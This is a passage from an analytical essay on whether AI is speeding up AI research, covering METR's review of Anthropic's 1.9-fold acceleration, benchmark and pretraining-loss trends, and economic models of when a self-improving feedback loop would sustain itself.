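Cotra's reasoning gives a rough check on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If research labour and experimental compute are equally important to finding better algorithms, and experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour must become nine times as productive, because algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity. Cotra's range for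 the increase in labour productivity is about four to nine times, and she raises it to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster.

Under the same assumptions, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would double the pace of algorithmic progress and make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. The twelvefold gain they reported in October would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. Both speed-ups are in the range METR considers plausible, but they depend on staff estimates that may be far too high. If the true gain were only twofold, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, and something else would have to explain most of a doubling in its pace.

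### Why readers have to rely on METR's judgment

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

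Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research.

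METR deserves some trust here because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking. But the team disagreed internally, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust the 1.9, which METR published with its interval and weaknesses, than the 80 per cent.

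McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", but doing so may be legally awkward. In a later post about OpenAI's data, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December following its stock-market listing, which restricts what it can safely disclose.

### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

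In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

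The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling caused by AI, and Mowshowitz cites its estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Both can be reconciled with METR's conclusion a few weeks later. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's own effect is about 1.6 times, which is above 1.5 but less than a doubling. METR also had newer models to work with, including some whose training ended in September or October.

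By early November, Anthropic had stated in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether she is right depends on two details of the definition. METR compared the current pace with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. An acceleration mostly due to AI satisfies a loose reading of the second condition but not a strict one, which requires AI alone to double the pace.

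In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work itself. This now appears to be happening, since people still direct most of the work.

### The industry-wide trend

In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster between April 2024 and December 2025 than it had before. This matches Anthropic's factor of 1.9, but the acceleration began before coding agents were common, so AI researchers' own tools can't explain it. The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may explain part of it. Since an acceleration as large as Anthropic's has happened before without much help from AI, its size alone is not evidence that AI was responsible.

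Since September 2024 the best score on the index has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year. OpenAI puts its own rate at 16.4 points. If the two figures are on the same scale, OpenAI is improving 17 per cent faster than the industry trend. That difference would be much less than a doubling, and a different choice of models or months could account for it.

These figures are at least partly compatible with METR's. Epoch AI tracks whichever public model is best, so its trend line doesn't steepen when a company catches up with the leaders. The line also can't include models that no outsider has tested. If Anthropic's internal models are improving twice as fast, the public trend should steepen once the company releases them or their successors. If the trend continues at 14 points a year through 2027, either Anthropic's acceleration did not last or much of it was catching up. A delay in releases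 could also keep the trend from steepening for a while, so distinguishing these explanations would require knowing when the company finished training each model.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates by several organisations put the doubling time at around four months. Like the acceleration in the ECI, this faster growth began too early for coding agents to have caused it.

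The horizon is a poor measure of the past year's progress, however, because METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. If a model completes nearly all of them, even the longest, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent at a length beyond any task in the test, and small changes in a few results can move that point by many hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", which is consistent with both a steady trend and a much faster one.

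This problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50 per cent horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. At an 80 per cent success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Opus 4.5 therefore appeared to continue the trend only at the 50 per cent success rate.

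A test with enough long tasks could settle whether AI models are improving faster. If the industry's rate rose from 14 ECI points a year to 1.9 times that, and five points still corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, the horizon would double every 2.3 months instead of every 4.3.

### Benchmarks compared with real work

Some forecasters use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's AECI scores to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Naam contrasts such estimates with the real tasks at OpenAI and Google, where agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that are minutes long.

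The time horizon estimated from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's real tasks, a gap of about five doublings. If each doubling takes 4.3 months, real work could be following the same trend a little less than two years behind, so the gap alone doesn't show that progress on real work is slower. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than expected from either METR's trend or the forecast scenario *AI 2027*.

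If this continues, progress on benchmarks will increasingly overstate progress in research. But the record covers only a few months, and changes in what staff delegate affect it. It also comes from OpenAI, so it can't show whether Anthropic's pace doubled. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data.

Other evidence also suggests that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. In March 2026, METR reported that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. That would make the scores too high, but it would distort the measured rate of improvement only if the rejected share changed from one model to the next.

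One could also measure progress by counting discoveries instead of comparing test scores. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. Discoveries matter in themselves, and companies can't raise the count by training a model for a particular test. But the count can also rise because more people are looking. If twice as many people search for security flaws and each finds as many as before, the number found doubles without any help from AI. A fair comparison would have to hold search effort and the importance of the discoveries constant.

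METR studied attribution more directly using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It classified individual improvements by whether people or AI agents had contributed them. This can show who supplied each gain, which a rising curve can't, but the contest covers only a small and unusually well-defined problem.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

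On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any later training. A model reads a text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity, or loss, is:

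loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 (40 per cent), and the newest models are below 0.8 (above 45 per cent).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) describe a trend across 13 models in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

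By this measure OpenAI's progress is seven times as fast as before, while its rate on the capability index is only slightly above the industry's. Much of the difference comes from the slow baseline, which makes the ratio large. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. During those years OpenAI improved its models mostly through later training and reasoning, which this measure doesn't capture. The ratio therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models as a whole now improve seven times as fast.

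Mowshowitz also passes on a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a text add up to 90. If the old tokenizer divides the text into 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.9. If the new one divides it into 90, the average is 1.0, although the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction, the switch could hide some of the progress made after GPT-4 and make the earlier trend look too flat. A tokenizer change couldn't easily explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again.

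There are also doubts about the test set, which comes from OpenAI's own codebase and which OpenAI acknowledges is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. One outside result comes from Microsoft, which measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that another company can use the test, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's trend.

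The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* lists weaknesses that OpenAI itself mentions, including that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Equal falls in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.84 to 0.76 would remove a third.

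Even if the acceleration is real, OpenAI doesn't attribute most of it to AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* cites a footnote in which the company mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR estimates that AI played a much larger role at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, but OpenAI's statement is also about the loss after pretraining, while METR's is about benchmark scores, which also reflect everything a company does to a model after pretraining.

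## Calculating whether the loop can keep itself going

AI can speed up AI research for years without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback loop would have to be to sustain itself. They estimate that it had about 60 per cent of the necessary strength in mid-2026, but changing one disputed number in the calculation would make it strong enough.

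### A model of research that includes AI

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the amount by which researchers improve a technology in a year depends on research labour, *L*, and on the level the technology has already reached, *A*:

yearly improvement in *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponents describe two obstacles, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls stepping on toes and fishing out. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so λ is at most 1. With a λ of 0.5, four times as many researchers achieve only twice as much. Good ideas also get harder to find, which makes β positive. With a β of 0.6, doubling *A* multiplies the yearly improvement by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. The improvement would have to double to keep percentage growth constant, so the percentage growth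 from a team of fixed size keeps slowing.

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues add that better algorithms and more training compute make models more capable, and that capable models do part of the research. Better algorithms therefore affect later improvements both directly, as in Jones's model, and through the research that better models do. The total elasticity, *E*, combines the two effects:

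*E* = direct elasticity + (elasticity of capability to algorithms × elasticity of improvement to capability)

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4. If 1 per cent better algorithms make models 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.15 per cent, the route through AI adds 0.3, so *E* is 0.7. If models were three times as useful to research, that route would add 0.9, so *E* would be 1.3.

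Acceleration is self-sustaining only if *E* is greater than 1. In that case, a 1 per cent rise in *A* increases the yearly improvement by more than 1 per cent, so the percentage growth rate rises even with the same people and chips.

### Three possible paths

If *E* is constant, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies the yearly improvement by 2^*E*. The next doubling needs an improvement twice as large, so it takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months, and people and chips stay the same.

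| *E* | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 78 | 30 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 4.7 years |

AI helps build better AI in every row, but the explosion that Good considered unquestionable happens only in the last one. At an *E* of 0.7, every system can design a better successor, yet each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people still make Good's inference by assuming that fully automating AI research is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

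Passing 1 isn't necessarily dramatic either. At an *E* of 1.05, the tenth doubling still takes almost nine months.

At 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of them add up to only 12/(1 − 0.812), or about 64 months, so in the formula efficiency becomes infinite at that point. This happens because the formula lets every gain feed back immediately, whereas developers have to train a new model before it can help with research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit into 64 months, and each adds a finite gain. Efficiency then stays finite, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

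Training a leading model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. At an *E* of 1.3, the eighth doubling would take less than three months. From then on, each new model would have to bring more than one doubling, or developers would have to train models faster.

### Where the 15 per cent threshold comes from

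Nobody has measured *E* directly. Cunningham and colleagues get around this by combining people, AI systems and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. They can then rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

To rewrite the condition, let *a* be the direct elasticity, *b* the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to research effort, and *x* and *c* the last two factors. The original condition is *a* + *b*·*x*·*c* > 1. Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives [*b*/(1 − *a*)]·*x*·*c* > 1.

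The fraction *b*/(1 − *a*) is the return to research. Rising effort speeds up percentage growth in efficiency by *b* times the growth rate of effort, while rising efficiency slows it by (1 − *a*) times the growth rate of efficiency. When progress is steady, the two effects cancel out, so *b*/(1 − *a*) equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. One can therefore calculate the return from these two growth rates without knowing how duplicated work or scarce ideas affect research. The product of the three factors, which measures the strength of the loop, differs from *E*, but both pass 1 at the same point.

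Cunningham and colleagues use these values:

- **Return to research: 1.** A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues has algorithmic efficiency tripling every year. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled as well.
- **Capability gained from algorithms: 6.5.** This comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. A doubling of compute goes with about 4.5 more points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

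The remaining factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

If a company increases its research effort by 15 per cent and the return is 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 15 per cent too, which adds about one ECI point. If that point makes the company's research another 15 per cent more productive, the gain equals the original increase and the process can repeat. If it makes research only 9 per cent more productive, the next rounds add about 5 per cent and 3 per cent, and the effect dies out.

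Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, the loop at Anthropic would keep itself going if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

### How the 9 per cent was estimated

The estimate of 9 per cent uses the period from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear speed-up at the start of this period and a fourfold speed-up at the end, based on Anthropic's staff survey. Spreading a fourfold increase evenly over 16 points gives ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to increase about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

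The 9 per cent figure may well be too high, because staff may have overestimated their gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely. A lower figure for comparison comes from Kwa (2026), whose models of Anthropic's code output all give an uplift above 2. A twofold uplift would mean about 4 per cent per point.

The survey also asked about people's own output, but research effort includes experimental compute, which a coding agent doesn't create. If labour accounts for half of research effort, four times as much labour gives only twice as much effort, and the result is again 4 per cent. Twice as much labour would give 2 per cent.

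The two numbers in the calculation also describe different models. Staff estimated a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Mythos Preview led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 20 points, the gain would be 7 per cent per point.

The recent figure could, however, be much higher than the average. Suppose the first eight points raised research effort by a factor of only 1.2 and the next eight raised it from 1.2 to 4. The effect would then be about 2 per cent per point in the first half and about 15 per cent in the second, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

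Even the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff estimated in October doesn't clearly pass the threshold, because the models had also improved by then. If they were 10 points better than Opus 4.8, uplift would have grown by an average of just under 10 per cent per point since February 2025, and by 11 per cent per point over the last 10 points, when it rose from fourfold to twelvefold.

### A tenfold estimate that reverses the verdict

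The threshold is as uncertain as the 9 per cent. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when improvements from every stage of training are counted. If effort still triples each year, the return to research would be ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

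The table shows how the threshold changes with each of the assumptions.

| Algorithmic efficiency, yearly growth | Research effort, yearly growth | ECI points per doubling of efficiency | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 4.5 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 4.5 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 4.5 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 | 12% |

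The verdict would be reversed only if algorithms improved much faster than research effort grew. Companies that make more progress because they put in more effort don't have a higher return to research. Effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that ran coding models for its own staff increased 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out because it was probably still a small part of spending.

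One way to check a set of assumptions is to compare the progress it predicts with the pace Epoch AI observes, about 14 ECI points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If each doubling of compute or algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, this growth and a yearly tripling of efficiency should together add about 17 points a year, slightly more than observed. With a tenfold yearly increase in efficiency, the prediction rises to 25 points, far above the observed pace.

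Anyone who accepts the tenfold estimate therefore has to change something else. If each doubling is worth only 2.8 points, the predicted pace drops to about 15 points a year, but the threshold rises to 12 per cent and the loop again falls short. The lower value is plausible because models with more compute also tend to be newer, so comparing them with older models can overstate the effect of compute by including gains from better algorithms. Alternatively, growth in training compute may have slowed since 2024, though public data are too scarce to tell. If it has slowed, the threshold of 7 per cent could still be right.

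In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper therefore doesn't prove that AI can't sustain its own acceleration, nor does the tenfold estimate prove that it already does.

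### Why a doubled pace does not prove the condition

METR found that Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before. This doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself could produce about the same speed-up.

Suppose that hiring and chip purchases would by themselves raise algorithmic efficiency by 20 per cent a year. Each gain leads to better models, which bring a further gain half as large. The total is 20 + 10 + 5 + …, or 40 per cent a year. AI therefore doubles the pace for as long as staff and chips keep growing. If they stop growing, the initial 20 per cent disappears and progress slows.

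A loop of strength *s*, where *s* is below 1, eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − *s*). At a strength of 0.6, progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as without AI. So a doubling is about what we'd expect from a strong loop that can't sustain itself.

Some critics of METR's study doubt that the loop contributed even that much. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. When Mythos Preview appeared, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its lead. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall acceleration, but growth in chips for experiments and in spending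 on agents could still explain part of it.

The most direct test would be to keep a company's staff and compute fixed for a year or two and see whether the doubling time kept getting shorter. No leading company is likely to volunteer for this. The next best test is to subtract the contribution of outside inputs, which requires data that companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company and how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI agents.

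As a cheap substitute for a randomised experiment, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers say doubling either alone would achieve little, better AI researchers will soon run short of chips.

### A large speed-up that fades

A loop that can't sustain itself can still change AI very quickly. Forethought expects progress to speed up at first when AI takes over the research, then possibly slow down again if the loop is too weak.

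If full automation suddenly made research ten times as fast in the example with an *E* of 0.7, the doubling time would drop from 12 months to 1.2 months, and the first three doublings would take four and a half months. But each doubling would still take 23 per cent longer than the one before, so after about 11 doublings the doubling time would be back to 12 months. By then almost four years would have passed, and algorithmic efficiency would have risen about 2,000-fold. Without automation, the same 11 doublings would have taken about 38 years.

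Research running at ten times its old speed will not necessarily keep getting faster. In this example, the doubling time lengthens from the second doubling on. There is still a 2,000-fold improvement even though *E* is below 1, so a value below 1 does not rule out large gains. The size of the initial jump and the value of *E* are separate questions, and a policy for the next four years might depend more on the jump.

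*E* can also change over time. If a shortage of some input makes AI less useful to research, *E* can drop from above 1 to below it. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst a growth spurt.

### Better chips and more chip factories

The calculations so far treat chips as an outside input, but AI could also help design and make them. Forethought distinguishes three loops and gives very rough odds that each would accelerate by itself once AI did all the work in it. The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

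| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training new models: months | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies and their equipment suppliers | Adapting factories and making the chips: many months | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with the help of robots | Building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold |

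Effective compute counts better software as additional computing power. The last column gives Forethought's estimate of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. The loops add to one another. Forethought estimates a 75 per cent chance that the software and chip technology loops together would lead to acceleration, and a 90 per cent chance that all three would.

The slowest loop has the highest estimated odds of sustaining itself because production scales with the number of robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, output more than doubles.

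For chip technology, Forethought relies on historical data in which each doubling of hardware research brought roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a similar ratio. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings.

The same figures showed chip research getting harder, and both readings are correct. A constant number of researchers would have failed to keep up the pace. Doubling the number of researchers with each doubling would have been far more than enough, but that was impossible as long as the researchers were people.

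The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the alternative in 1985, in an example that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells. If AI does all the research behind Moore's law, doubling the speed of computers also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, for a total of four years. The example ignores rising difficulty, but if each doubling takes 15 per cent more work than the last, roughly as in the history of chips, the doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and the total rises to only 4.7 years.

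Manufacturing time is a much bigger obstacle. A better chip design doesn't speed up research until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. If that takes a year, doublings can't follow one another every few weeks unless each new generation of chips is many times better than the last. Past research spending also paid for laboratories and test equipment, not just thinking. Forethought therefore expects AI's thinking alone to produce fewer than five doublings, though probably more than one.

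### The loop through revenue

AI companies can also use income from their current models to buy more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about two dollars an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. It might earn 20 or even 200 dollars an hour. At 20 dollars, each hour of work would pay for itself and nine more chip-hours.

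This margin probably wouldn't last. As more AI workers compete for the same jobs, the price of their work should fall towards the cost of running the chips. Factories also can't produce chips as fast as customers can order them. An AI company can buy a larger share of existing chips, but that leaves fewer for its competitors.

Cunningham and colleagues say that growth in companies' ability to afford chips and data is "self-evidently already occurring", but they note that outside investment still funds most of AI companies' spending. As long as it does, the growth in chips depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue from the models.

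Whether the loop is self-sustaining can therefore depend on which inputs count as part of it. If chips are an outside input, faster progress that requires more chips every year isn't self-sustaining. But if AI earns the money for the chips, the growth in chips is part of the loop. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the loop sustains itself, so anyone who claims it does should state which inputs they hold fixed.

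Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for combining such loops. They put all the elasticities into a table that shows how strongly each growing input raises the growth of every other. Acceleration sustains itself if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a number calculated from the whole table, is greater than 1. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, this amounts to adding the strengths of the loops. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the loop through training compute and data 0.25, and the loop through research compute 0.2, the total is 1.05. That is just enough to sustain an acceleration, although each loop would fade by itself.

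Only the first of those three numbers comes from an estimate. Estimating the other two would require measuring how much AI's capabilities add to revenue and to the whole economy, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on either. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so even a total above 1 could take years to show.

### Comparing estimates of the loop's strength

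Published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because some describe the loop as it is now and others describe how it would work once AI had taken over the research.

| Source | What the estimate describes | Strength (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | The current loop | 0.1–0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop from early 2025 to mid-2026, when people still did much of the research | 0.6 |
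| Davidson and Houlden, cited by Forethought | The software loop when AI does all the research | 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) |

Naam (2026) writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, compared with only 1.7 times by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. With their threshold, Naam's range corresponds to a gain of 1.5 to 3 per cent per ECI point, or a total research uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points instead of 4.

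That assumption isn't extreme. If AI doubled what staff produce and labour accounts for half of research effort, the uplift would be 1.4. The two estimates therefore differ by no more than the uncertainty in the staff survey. Naam himself expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

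The estimate of 1.2 applies to a different case, in which AI does all the research. Software that runs twice as efficiently then provides twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, an idea on which Davidson and his co-authors build their 2026 model. In Jones's equation, research labour then grows in proportion to *A*, so the exponent of *A* rises from 1 − β to 1 − β + λ. The exponent exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if doubling research labour eventually more than doubles efficiency.

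Davidson and Houlden estimate that each doubling of research labour would produce 1.2 doublings of software progress, making software about 2.3 times as good. The low end of their range would make it only 1.3 times as good, and the high end 12 times. Forethought also cites Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of software, which range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings. Most of both ranges is above 1 doubling, but a substantial part is below, so Forethought's odds of about 50 per cent for the software loop seem reasonable.

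Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) also studied the history of software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson found that progress did not sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback, such as AI doing research. This doesn't contradict the 1.2 figure, because writing software doesn't increase the number of people who can write it.

Cunningham and colleagues use a return to research of 1, which would put a fully automated software loop almost exactly at the threshold. But their measure of effort includes experimental compute, which AI researchers can't increase just by working harder. If the number of chips for experiments stays fixed, the automated loop's strength would be below 1.

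All these models may also leave out a source of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Davidson and his co-authors model an explosion in efficiency, with ever more AI researchers of the same ability. AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so the model gives something like a lower bound. Nobody has a good way to quantify that contribution, because researchers don't agree on what a doubling of intelligence would mean.

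## Looking for what could slow or stop the loop

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that the loop keeps the same strength as AI improves. But the loop weakens whenever researchers run short of something that better AI can't supply. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but one could still appear if the loop has to run for longer.

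### Experiments that need chips

A company might have enough chips for 50 large experiments a year and use AI to add the equivalent of thousands of researchers. If they can predict which experiments would fail, the company learns far more from the 50 it runs. Labour and compute are then **substitutes**, because more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a large experiment, the company still tests 50 ideas a year and the rest go untested. Labour and compute are then **complements**.

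The elasticity of substitution shows which case is closer to the truth. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Compute and workers are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and at 0 the company needs them in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. One gives 2.58, which means a company would use six times as much compute per worker if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. The other gives −0.10, which they can't distinguish from 0.

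The versions define compute differently. In the first, it means raw processing, which became much cheaper relative to staff. Companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, as one would expect if chips can replace labour. In the second, it means experiments as large as the training of a leading model. If processing becomes half as expensive but a leading model needs ten times as much of it, one such experiment costs five times as much. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

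If the second version is right, even unlimited AI labour would soon stop helping. The loop could then sustain itself only if progress would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which version is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments a company can run constant, but testing the second version requires knowing how that number changed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

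The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. If the ratio of experiments to training rose over the decade, it could distort both elasticities, though a constant ratio would leave them unchanged. The first version is also uncertain. Its elasticity dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

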